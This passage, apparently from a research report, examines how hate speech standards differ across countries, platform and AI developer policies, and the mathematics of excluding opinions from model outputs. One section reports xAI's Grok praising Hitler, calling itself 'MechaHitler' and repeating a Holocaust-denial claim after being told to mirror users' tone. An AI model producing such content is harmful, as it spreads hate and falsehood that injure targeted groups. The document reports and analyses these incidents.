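The model results in CREHate are now mainly of historical interest. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6 per cent of American labels and 74.7 per cent of Singaporean ones. On posts where all five raters from a country agreed, it matched 95 per cent of American labels and 87 per cent of Singaporean ones, so inconsistent raters don't explain the gap. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4's match with Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3 per cent.

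Few studies have directly tested newer models against separate labels from each country. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) comes closest, but it used memes, which combine pictures and text. Raters in different countries agreed on 74 per cent of the memes on average, while raters in the United States and India agreed on only 67 per cent. All five models it tested matched the American labels best, even when the meme and the instructions were in the main language of another country.

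In October 2026, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (*To Jev or Not?*) gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the written definition behind each of four datasets. This changed up to 28 per cent of a model's labels, but it brought them significantly closer to the human raters' labels in only 29 per cent of comparisons and moved them further away just as often. The test did not compare countries, but given these results, a developer can't assume that describing a country's standard in a prompt will make a model apply it as people there would.

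With the definition, GPT-6 Sol scored 98 out of 100 on HateCheck's artificial test sentences but only 68 on a set of real social media comments. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the comments, since no model can agree with all the raters when they contradict each other.

Researchers now often use language models to label text too, which could pass a model's national bias on to classifiers trained on its labels. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an audit of online hate in Singapore, found that models differed on how much hate there was and that the targets of hate differed sharply between three language communities in the city, so one set of labels may not suit all of Singapore.

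### One written policy for every country

A company can write one policy and pay people to apply it, instead of asking what each country considers hateful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that any of them had called hateful, so that the labels followed the policy consistently.

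This method makes the labels depend less on the raters' values and more on those of whoever wrote the policy. Raters still disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.64 for American tweets, 0.63 for Indian, 0.53 for Nigerian and 0.51 for Kenyan. Each team labelled tweets from its own country, so these figures measure how consistently each team applied the policy, not how far the countries differ.

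Twitter itself enforced the policy weakly. Five months later, only about 20 per cent of the hateful tweets were gone, hardly more than the share of other tweets. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that the moderators Twitter reported could have prevented a meaningful share of users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but very little in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese, even though the same written policy applied to all of these languages.

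Like the detectors in *HATEDAY*, newer models flag too much harmless speech to replace moderators. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. The best conventional classifiers can still help moderators choose which tweets to read first, because the 3.2 per cent of tweets they scored highest included about half of all the hateful ones.

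## The rules of platforms and AI developers

Companies decide most of what people may post online and what a chatbot will say, and they can change their rules much faster than a legislature can change a law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists 25 versions of its hate speech policy dated between May 2018 and February 2024, or about one every three months.

### Facebook and Holocaust denial

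In 2017 Facebook left Holocaust denial online almost everywhere. According to The Forward's *Leaked Facebook Document Shows Lax Policy On Holocaust Deniers*, Facebook's internal guidelines required moderators to remove it in only four of the 14 countries where it was illegal: France, Germany, Israel and Austria. Facebook had concluded that only those four prosecuted companies over it, and it removed denial only where it risked prosecution or losing access to the country. JTA, a Jewish news agency, quotes a passage stating that the company "does not welcome local law" that stands in the way of an open and connected world.

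In a July 2018 interview, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, defended leaving Holocaust denial online. Segarra (2018), in *They're Not 'Intentionally Getting It Wrong.'*, reports that he called denial deeply offensive to him as a Jew. But he thought people get things wrong without meaning to, and that a platform can't easily judge their intent.

In October 2020 Facebook banned any content that "denies or distorts the Holocaust", in every country. In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*, Bickert (2020) said the company acted because of rising antisemitism and widespread ignorance, citing a survey in which almost a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 39 said that the Holocaust was a myth, that it had been exaggerated or that they weren't sure. Facebook therefore treated a false belief's spread as a reason to remove it, whereas a popularity threshold like the one Sorensen and colleagues propose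 would count that spread as a reason to keep it. Bickert didn't answer Zuckerberg's point about intent, but the ban made intent irrelevant, much as French and German judges do when they presume that denial is harmful.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and loosened it worldwide. The table applies the old and new wording, both from Meta's *Hateful conduct*, to seven invented statements.

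| Statement | Before 7 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Women should not serve in the police" | Banned | Allowed |
| "My religion teaches that gay people should not be teachers" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Men are superior to women" | Banned | Unclear |
| "Women should lose the vote" | Banned | Banned |
| "Gay people are paedophiles" | Banned | Banned |
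| "The Holocaust never happened" | Banned | Banned |

Meta still removes claims that a group is mentally ill, except when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. It justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" and the casual use of words such as "weird". Users may therefore call gay people mentally ill, but not Muslims or Black people.

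It is unclear whether Meta's new policy bans the fourth statement. The old policy gave "I believe that males are superior to females" as an example of banned speech. The new one drops that example and names only unsupported comparisons of inherent intelligence. A post repeating the survey statement that men make better political leaders would be easier to defend under the new wording.

Meta bans calls to deny a group political rights, so the campaigner who calmly demands that women lose the vote breaks its rule, although the case was unclear under two of the research definitions. But Meta allows the claim that homosexuality is a disorder, for which Finland's Supreme Court convicted Päivi Räsänen. A Finn who wants that claim removed from Facebook has to send Meta a legal removal request, an option the policy offers to users in the European Union.

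Summaries of Meta's policy rewrite sometimes overstate it. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) includes comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the content that Meta now allows. Meta deleted them from one list, but its current policy bans them as harmful stereotypes. Meta also removed from that list descriptions of women as household objects and of transgender people as "it", and the current policy doesn't name them elsewhere.

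Zuckerberg said that Meta's old restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and pointed to recent elections. Most Americans still tell Gallup that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, so the polls don't support him if he meant that most Americans had turned against gay people. He has a better case if he meant that Americans want people to be free to argue about these topics. Skaaning and Krishnarajan found that most Americans would allow statements offensive to minorities, while most Germans would not. The new rule also applies to Germans, and about 95 per cent of the people who use Meta's services live outside the United States.

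That last figure comes from the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Meta created the board in 2020 to review its decisions about individual posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on posts but not its policy recommendations. In April 2025 the board published its first 11 decisions since the rewrite, made 17 recommendations, and criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily", without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

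The rewrite did not affect the outcome of any of the 11 cases. A majority of the board let Meta keep up two videos objecting to transgender women in a women's bathroom and in girls' sport, because the videos concerned a public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence. The board ordered Meta to remove a German post that portrayed immigrants in general as gang rapists, partly because anti-migrant feeling was rising before an election. It found that two images of South Africa's apartheid-era flag broke one of Meta's rules, but left them up because it gave international standards on free expression priority over the rule's wording.

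In its June 2025 reply, which it added to the case page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), Meta said it had assessed the risks before the rewrite and promised only to "assess the feasibility" of the human rights review that the board wanted. The board had also asked Meta to drop the word "transgenderism", which many transgender people consider derogatory. Meta was still assessing that request in March 2026, according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning*.

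Meta removes the harshest attacks on a group only if they clearly target more than half of its members, so a post calling "lots of" immigrants rapists can stay up. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta instead presume an attack targets more than half unless the post clearly indicates otherwise. Meta rejected this recommendation outright, objecting in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) that users would have to explain themselves too often and legitimate speech would suffer.

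Meta's enforcement changed more than the wording of its rules. Facebook removed about 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79 per cent. On Instagram the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* reports that an Australian inquiry into antisemitism heard these figures in July 2026. Meta had also stopped searching for most hateful posts automatically and now relies more on users to report them. Its policy director, Benjamin Good, would not say how much of the fall this explained. He denied that antisemitic content had increased, but the inquiry heard that Jewish groups had made substantial complaints of an increase. Removal counts can't settle that dispute, because they fall both when there is less hate and when a company searches for it less.

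### What AI developers write down

A platform's policy limits what its users post, while an AI developer's rules also shape what its model writes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules that restrict hateful content or guide their models' judgement about it, but none of the three companies asks its models to match the opinions of a population. On contested questions, OpenAI and Anthropic prefer their models to give a balanced account, which is closer to Overton pluralism.

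OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. Users cannot override "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", but they can change the default "Assume an objective point of view". Another rule has the model present perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum". A user who asked whether homosexuality is justifiable would therefore get an overview and could then ask for the strongest case that it never is, though the model would have to judge whether that case had become hateful.

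The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows for national differences. The company commits to being open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those it makes "due to local laws". This commitment doesn't specify which laws OpenAI would follow, or whether it would obey a ban on defending same-sex relationships.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out a few absolute prohibitions for the company's model, Claude, concerning dangers such as weapons of mass destruction. Hateful speech is not among them, so Claude has to weigh values such as free expression and the protection of vulnerable groups. On questions where informed people disagree because of their values, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteer an opinion. Operators, the businesses that build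 products on the model, may adjust this default within limits. The constitution also warns against "false balance", so Claude should reject Holocaust denial even in a country where many people believe it.

Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI bans generating content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech", but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. A researcher who wants a model to reproduce prejudiced survey answers might qualify for an exception, but Google decides whether she does. The policy does not list different standards for different countries.

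### Governments that push in different directions

China regulates the opinions in a model's output directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that undermines state power or national unity or promotes ethnic hatred. Providers must also prevent discrimination on grounds that include ethnicity, belief and sex, but the list doesn't name sexual orientation.

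A technical standard specifies how to test compliance with these duties. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The 5 per cent limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. These rules became a national standard in November 2025.

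European Union law leaves the definition of illegal speech mostly to its member states. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and public debate, and can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they don't comply. The act doesn't require platforms to remove prejudiced speech that is legal. The first fine under the act, 120 million euros against the social network X in December 2025, was for transparency failures, such as misleading verification badges.

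Sharma (2025), in *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards place marginalised groups*, argues that the changes probably breach Meta's duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. If this is right, a worldwide rule written with American politics in mind could break the law in other countries.

In July 2025 President Trump put pressure on AI companies by signing an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance for applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

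The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. It also doesn't ban rules that exclude certain opinions. A developer can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions and specifications, which makes a published rule against hateful content safer for the developer than a hidden one. But officials have to decide whether a model's refusal to call homosexuality a disorder reflects medical fact or ideology, and their answer could change with the administration.

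### The Grok cases

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. On 8 July 2025 it published posts praising Hitler, and in some called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the instruction, deleted posts and later apologised.

xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. It had told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering, and Grok had repeated the views of extremist users. The people writing to Grok that day weren't a sample of any country's population. Still, the episode shows what can happen when a developer tells a model to take its opinions from the people around it without an effective exclusion boundary.

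The next day, a court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to about 50 of Grok's posts, but not to the whole chatbot. Prosecutors had complained of insults to President Erdoğan, to the republic's founder, Atatürk, and to religious values, and they opened an investigation. Part of the Turkish case concerned the head of state's reputation, so a company that removes whatever a court objects to will protect that reputation as well as minorities attacked in antisemitic posts.

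In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The post drew more than a million views, and Grok later produced a correction. Paris prosecutors added the matter to an existing investigation of X. In February 2026 they searched the company's Paris offices and summoned Musk for an interview in April. At that point no court had ruled on whether anyone had committed an offence. It is hard to attribute a chatbot's answer to anyone when no employee wrote or approved it.

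### One worldwide rule or rules by country

A company that wants one rule to satisfy every country's law has to exclude everything that any of them bans. If E₁ is the excluded set for the first country, E₂ for the second and so on, the worldwide set is

E = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

where ∪ means that an answer is in E if it is in at least one of the national sets. With Finland and Russia on the list, the model could call homosexuality neither a disorder nor normal. Every additional country can only enlarge the set. The alternative is a worldwide rule that reflects the company's own standard, as Meta's does, which leaves content online that some countries prohibit.

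A worldwide rule is cheap to run and easy to explain. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested the June 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to screen text. That version checked for the same 11 kinds of harmful content everywhere, ignored the legal details of individual countries, and couldn't be retrained by its users. The study compared it with GPT-4o on 1,592 German newspaper comments, after giving GPT-4o a written definition based on German newspapers' own codes. GPT-4o did better. The definition may have helped, but GPT-4o is also a different model, so the test can't separate the two effects.

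To apply rules by country, a service first estimates where the user is, usually from their internet address. It then adds that country's rule to the model's hidden instructions or runs a national filter over the finished answer. The model stays the same, so the company can change one country's rule without retraining. For slurs, Meta already combines a worldwide ban with a separate word list for each market. The Oversight Board recommended adding "murzyn", a contested Polish word for a Black person, to the Polish list, and Meta began a review by regional staff to decide whether to add it.

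Local rules take more work to maintain and are easy to evade. A German can use a virtual private network, which hides the user's location, to read what the German filter removes. Telling a model to follow a country's standard may also fail. Naming Singapore in the prompt brought GPT-4 no closer to Singaporean labels. Local rules also let governments decide what their own citizens can read. A gay teenager in Moscow would not get the accepting answer that a teenager in Helsinki could get from the same model.

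A rule can also apply outside the country that made it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove an unlawful post worldwide. Training an AI model can have a similar effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, and the model avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings even when run outside China. Anyone who downloads such a model can delete a separate filter, but has to retrain the model to change an exclusion learned in training, as the American company Perplexity did to make R1 answer those questions.

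## What removing opinions does to a distribution

Whatever rule a company adopts, removing an answer that people give raises the shares of the remaining answers. The more people who give the removed answer, the larger the increase.

Suppose a survey in two invented countries asks whether homosexuality is justifiable. In country C, 5 per cent of adults say "never", 35 per cent "sometimes" and 60 per cent "always". In country D, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A developer excludes "never" in both.

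### Scaling up the remaining answers

Let P(y) be the share of the population that gives answer y, E the excluded set, and p the combined share of the answers in E. Once the developer removes E, the remaining shares add up to only 1 − p. Renormalisation divides each of them by 1 − p, so that they add up to one again:

Q(y) = P(y) / (1 − p) for answers outside E

Q(y) = 0 for answers in E

In C, "sometimes" rises from 35 to 37 per cent and "always" from 60 to 63 per cent. In D, "sometimes" rises from 30 to 75 per cent and "always" from 10 to 25 per cent. The remaining answers represent 95 of every 100 adults in C but only 40 of every 100 in D. Someone who sampled the remaining answers in D would think "always" two and a half times as common as it is.

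Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Renormalisation moves probability p from the excluded answers to the others, so the distance is exactly p, which is 0.05 in C and 0.60 in D.

Language model training mostly relies on another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y) / P(y))

Here Σ is the sum over all answers, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. For every permitted answer, Q(y)/P(y) equals 1/(1 − p), so the divergence is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.051 in C and 0.916 in D.

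By this measure, Q is the closest distribution to P that avoids E, as Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. To see why, let R be any distribution that avoids E. On the permitted answers, P(y) equals (1 − p)Q(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − ln(1 − p)

The last term is the same for every R. KL(R‖Q) can't be negative, and it is zero only when R is Q.

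Any distribution that shares out the removed probability among the permitted answers, without lowering any of them, is at total variation distance p from D, so total variation doesn't single out Q in this way. Only Q keeps the permitted answers in the same proportions as in D, where "sometimes" is three times as likely as "always".

A developer can produce Q by sampling answers until one falls outside E. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that this method gives exactly the renormalised distribution. The method takes an average of 1.05 attempts per answer in C and 2.5 in D.

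Blocking words while the model is writing avoids those extra attempts but gives a different result. Suppose half of a model's answers open with "I believe" and half with "It depends", and that 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second go on to condemn homosexuality. If the developer discards every answer that does so, "I believe" will open one in ten of the remaining answers. If she only blocks the condemning words, "I believe" will still open half of the answers, because the model has already written the opening by the time the block applies. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) applies the identity above to each next token and adds up the results over all the steps, calling the total a "projection tax".

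### Training a model on the reduced distribution

KL depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(P‖Q) weights each answer by its share of the population, so it includes the excluded answers. Q(y) is zero for those answers, so P(y)/Q(y) has a zero in the denominator and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. This happens in C as well as in D, although the rule hardly changes C.

Training on survey shares usually minimises the KL divergence KL(P‖M), where P is the population's distribution of answers and M is the model's. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models this way on national answers to the World Values Survey in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Jo's training penalty differs from KL(P‖M) only by a constant.

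Suppose the developer keeps D's survey shares as the target but separately pushes the share of "never" towards zero, while the other answers keep their relative proportions. The divergence is 2.1 when "never" makes up 1 per cent of the model's answers and 3.5 when it makes up 0.1 per cent. Every further tenfold cut adds about 1.4. The two goals conflict, so the final share of "never" depends on how heavily she weights each.

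She can avoid the conflict by deleting "never" from the survey data, rescaling the other shares, and training on the resulting distribution, Q. Cao and colleagues did much the same with non-answers, dropping "refuse to answer" from the human data before training.

Because a language model gives every token some probability, KL(Q‖M) is finite, and the model will still occasionally output "never". *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains models on answers that a safety filter has accepted, breaks this divergence into parts. It follows that if KL(Q‖M) equals δ, the model gives an excluded answer, one in E, with a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ).

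With δ at 0.05, the model outputs "never" at most 4.9 per cent of the time. That limit guarantees a large reduction in D but almost none in C, where only 5 per cent said "never" to begin with. A model that copied C's population with no exclusion would have a δ of 0.051. A small overall error therefore doesn't show that the exclusion worked, so the developer has to measure the excluded answers directly.

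A model may also fail to learn the differences between countries during training. Cao and colleagues tested their models on questions and countries not used in training. For one Llama 3 model, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.136 before training to 0.067 after it. When they put a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt, the trained model's distance was still only 0.076. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what survey answers look like in general. A model with this fault would make C and D too similar even before the developer excluded anything.

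Correcting the errors for one population can increase them for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), extra training on the five demographic groups that a Polish model matched worst, which were older Americans, reduced the model's bias by 16.8 per cent. After the training, the five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people.

### When a reward leaves only one answer

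Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. If every permitted answer earns 1 and every excluded answer earns 0, a model for D that answers "sometimes" every time gets the same perfect score as one that gives that answer 75 per cent of the time. The model can therefore stop answering "always" without losing any reward.

The usual remedy is to penalise moving away from the starting model. Dymetman shows that, as the weight of this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible distribution approaches the renormalised starting model. This equals Q only if the starting model already matched the population.

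A weak penalty can produce a model that repeats a single answer. Dymetman tested this with strings of three symbols, which were valid if their first and last symbols matched. Nine of the 27 possible strings were valid. The model chose each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it could not represent the renormalised distribution exactly. When the penalty was weak, the model produced one valid string more than 99 per cent of the time. Its total variation distance from the renormalised distribution was about 0.67, although the same kind of model could have reached about 0.37.

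The experiment is tiny, and a model that picks one of three survey answers can easily represent Q. Such a model could still collapse, since Dymetman found that even a model able to represent the target did so when the penalty was weak enough. A developer who checked only for excluded answers would find none, even if a permitted minority opinion had disappeared.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) recommends a different family of training objectives. One end of the range is KL divergence with the target distribution as the first argument, which penalises a model heavily for neglecting any permitted answer. This keeps more of the original diversity but loses some precision, so the model produces more excluded answers.

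### Caps, substitutes, abstention and description

The developer doesn't have to reduce "never" to zero and scale up the rest. The table shows the percentage shares that four methods would produce in D.

| Method | Never | Sometimes | Always | No answer | Total variation | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renormalise | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.916 |
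| Cap "never" at 5 per cent | 5 | 71 | 24 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.698 |
| Replace "never" with "sometimes" | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.989 |
| Decline instead of saying "never" | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.60 | Infinite |

A cap lets the model give excluded answers up to a fixed share, c. If p is larger than c, the total variation distance is p − c, and the cost becomes

KL(Q‖P) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

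A cap of 5 per cent changes nothing in C. In D it keeps the condemning view visible and makes KL(P‖Q) finite, but it removes almost as much probability as a complete ban. It also makes "never" equally common in the two countries, which hides the biggest difference between them. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) trains models with similar limits, though on refusals instead of opinions. It requires the probability of refusing to be high for unsafe requests and low for safe ones. Limits learned from an initial dataset worked poorly on new prompts, and the researchers switched to a larger one of 330,000 examples.

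Replacing an excluded answer with the nearest permitted one suits ordered scales. It does better than renormalisation on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability moves as well as how much. With the three answers one step apart, the distance in D is 0.60 for replacement and 0.75 for renormalisation, which moves some of the "never" answers all the way to "always". But replacement attributes a moderate opinion to people who rejected it, and makes D look 90 per cent moderate. On the survey's real 10-point scale, it would change a 1 to a 2, which is almost as strong a condemnation of homosexuality.

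If the model declines to answer whenever it would have said "never", the other two answers keep their true shares. The KL divergence is infinite only because the survey shares in this example include no refusals. But a test that leaves out refusals, like that of Santurkar and colleagues, would give this model 75 and 25 per cent, the same as a renormalised one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) write that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but that too many refusals make a model less useful and a neutral answer can have a hidden bias.

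Refusals also discourage researchers from testing the questions where exclusion matters most. Czolgowski and Iyasele considered using the survey's question on homosexuality but chose one about the importance of God, partly because the question on homosexuality was more likely to trigger refusals. The models answered all 31,500 queries.

A model can avoid all these distortions by describing the distribution, for example "60 per cent of adults in D say never, 30 per cent sometimes and 10 per cent always." Models also seem better at this than at giving each answer in the right proportion. Czolgowski and Iyasele report a comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which the percentages models stated were closer to human answers than sampled answers or token probabilities were.

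Description doesn't suit every use. A researcher who wants 1,000 simulated respondents needs individual answers, and a user who asks for a short story doesn't want percentages. The model also needs reliable figures for the country and the question. But if someone asks what people in D think, a description gives more information than any single sampled answer.

### The order of pooling and excluding

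A developer who wants one model for several countries may pool the answers from C and D with equal weight, in which case "never" makes up 32.5 per cent of the pool. Removing that answer leaves 47.5 per cent of the original pool from C and 20 per cent from D, so C supplies about 70 per cent of what remains. If she removes "never" from each country's answers first and then pools them with equal weight, each country still supplies half.

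In general, when she pools first, country i's share of the remaining weight is

wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where wᵢ is the country's original weight and pᵢ the share of its people who gave an excluded answer. The order can change which answer is the most common. Pooling first gives 48 per cent "sometimes" and 52 per cent "always", while excluding first gives 56 and 44 per cent.

One argument for pooling first is that it treats everyone with a permitted opinion equally. Excluding first preserves the balance between countries, but it gives each remaining person in D about 2.4 times the weight of one in C. Equal weights for countries are also somewhat arbitrary. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one component of a pool into two can increase its influence even if nobody changes their opinion.

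Ordinary averaging doesn't commute with conditioning, meaning that the order of the two steps matters. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, traces this objection to a 1975 paper by Dalkey. Geometric pooling avoids the problem by multiplying the shares together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescaling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that this method preserves the ratios between the remaining options when others are removed. For C and D, geometric pooling gives 57 per cent "sometimes" and 43 per cent "always" in either order.

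But geometric pooling doesn't give the proportions of a combined population. Before any exclusion, it puts "never" at 23 per cent, although 32.5 per cent of people in two equally large countries would say it. A developer who wants to match frequencies needs ordinary averaging and has to choose whether to average before or after excluding opinions. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), which is about combining the beliefs of experts, argues that the result needn't be the same in either order when people start from different beliefs.

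The same arithmetic applies within a country. If older and younger adults are equally numerous, and 60 per cent of the older group and 5 per cent of the younger group give an excluded answer, younger adults will supply 70 per cent of the answers that remain.

### What classifier errors add

For a multiple-choice question, a developer can simply delete an option. For free text, she needs a classifier, which will miss some excluded answers and remove some permitted ones. If m is the share of excluded answers that it misses and f the share of permitted answers that it wrongly removes, the total removed is

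r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

Suppose the classifier misses 20 per cent of the excluded answers everywhere and wrongly removes 2 per cent of the permitted ones in C. It then removes 5.9 per cent of C's answers, about a third of them by mistake. Country K has the same opinions as C, but its people use slang that the classifier misreads, so it wrongly removes 15 per cent of the permitted answers there. In total it removes 18.3 per cent of K's answers, 78 per cent of them by mistake. If the developer pools the two countries' answers before filtering, K's share falls from 50 to about 46 per cent.

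Missed answers matter more where the excluded opinion is common. After filtering and renormalisation, they make up mp/(1 − r) of the remaining answers. "Never" would make up about 1 per cent in C, but still 23 per cent in D with f at 2 per cent, even though the classifier catches four excluded answers in five.

These calculations assume that false alarms affect all permitted answers equally. A classifier that reacts to any mention of gay people might remove "always" more often than "sometimes", which would also distort the proportions among the permitted opinions.

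### One excluded set or several

Safety training can exclude the same content for everyone. The instructions for judging answers in *BSO* (2026), a safety training method, list 13 kinds of unsafe content, including "Discrimination, stereotypes, or injustice" and "Hate speech or offensive language". They don't mention the user's country.

Suppose instead that C prohibits the answer "never" and D prohibits "always". The table shows the percentage of answers that three rules would remove in each country.

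| Rule | Removed in C | Removed in D |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude "never" in both countries | 5 | 60 |
| Follow each country's own prohibition | 5 | 10 |
| Exclude both answers in both countries | 65 | 70 |

Excluding both answers everywhere leaves only "sometimes", so two countries that disagree sharply would appear to agree completely. Following each country's prohibition removes the least, but the model for D would output "never" two thirds of the time and the accepting answer not at all. A rule that keeps the answers close to the population's can still be unfair to the people it affects, so the choice between these rules depends on whose standard should count.

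### Removing viewpoints instead of answers

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement by training several weighted reward functions, each of which scores possible replies according to one viewpoint, or consistent set of preferences. The functions are pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the functions that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The developer can then train a model on each function and, whenever a user asks a question, pick a model at random according to the weights. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward functions matched people's divided votes better than any single fixed ranking could.

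They also prove that a developer can drop extreme viewpoints at a limited cost. They score each reward function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person. It counts as an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score, plus a margin that depends on the calibration error, ε. After the developer removes the outliers, the average squared error is at most

(√ε + 1/(β − 1))²

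If calibration is perfect at the start and β is 11, outliers have at most 10 per cent of the weight, and removing them causes an error of at most 0.01.

Removing outliers adds little error only because they are rare by definition. Suppose people choose between a reply that condemns homosexuality and one that accepts it, and 5 per cent in C and 60 per cent in D prefer the condemning reply. A reward function that ranks the condemning reply higher conflicts with the preferences of 95 per cent of people in C and counts as an outlier. In D it conflicts with the preferences of only 40 per cent, the lowest share possible, so the method keeps it. If the developer removes it anyway, the squared error for this pair of replies is 0.36, compared with 0.0025 in C. In a country where 95 per cent preferred the condemning reply, the accepting viewpoint would be the outlier.

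Dropping a reward function also removes its preferences on every other subject. A reward function that gives high scores to condemnations of homosexuality may also give high scores to common views on pensions or schools, and these views would lose weight too. The developer also cannot tell exactly whose views she is removing, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes, as Halpern and colleagues note.

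## What models aligned to different cultures say

A model that exactly matched the invented country D would answer "never" six times in ten, so it would reproduce the country's prejudice by definition. Real models match populations only roughly, so researchers have to test whether a model that matches a country's opinions more closely overall also reproduces its prejudices.

### Less Western models and human rights

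In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) looked for such a link in five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. BLOOM was trained on documents in 46 languages, and Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and sampled many answers to each. They then ranked countries by how closely their respondents' answers resembled the model's, and compared this ranking with measures of the five WEIRD traits, such as years of schooling and political rights. A score of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. For democracy, GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, while BLOOM and Qwen both scored 0.30. For being Western, GPT-3.5 scored 0.28, BLOOM 0.11 and Qwen 0.14. Even BLOOM's answers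 were closer to those of WEIRD countries than to those of other countries, but less so than GPT-3.5's.

Three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then checked each answer against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab states and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models judged that it broke an article. The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as violations.

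| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
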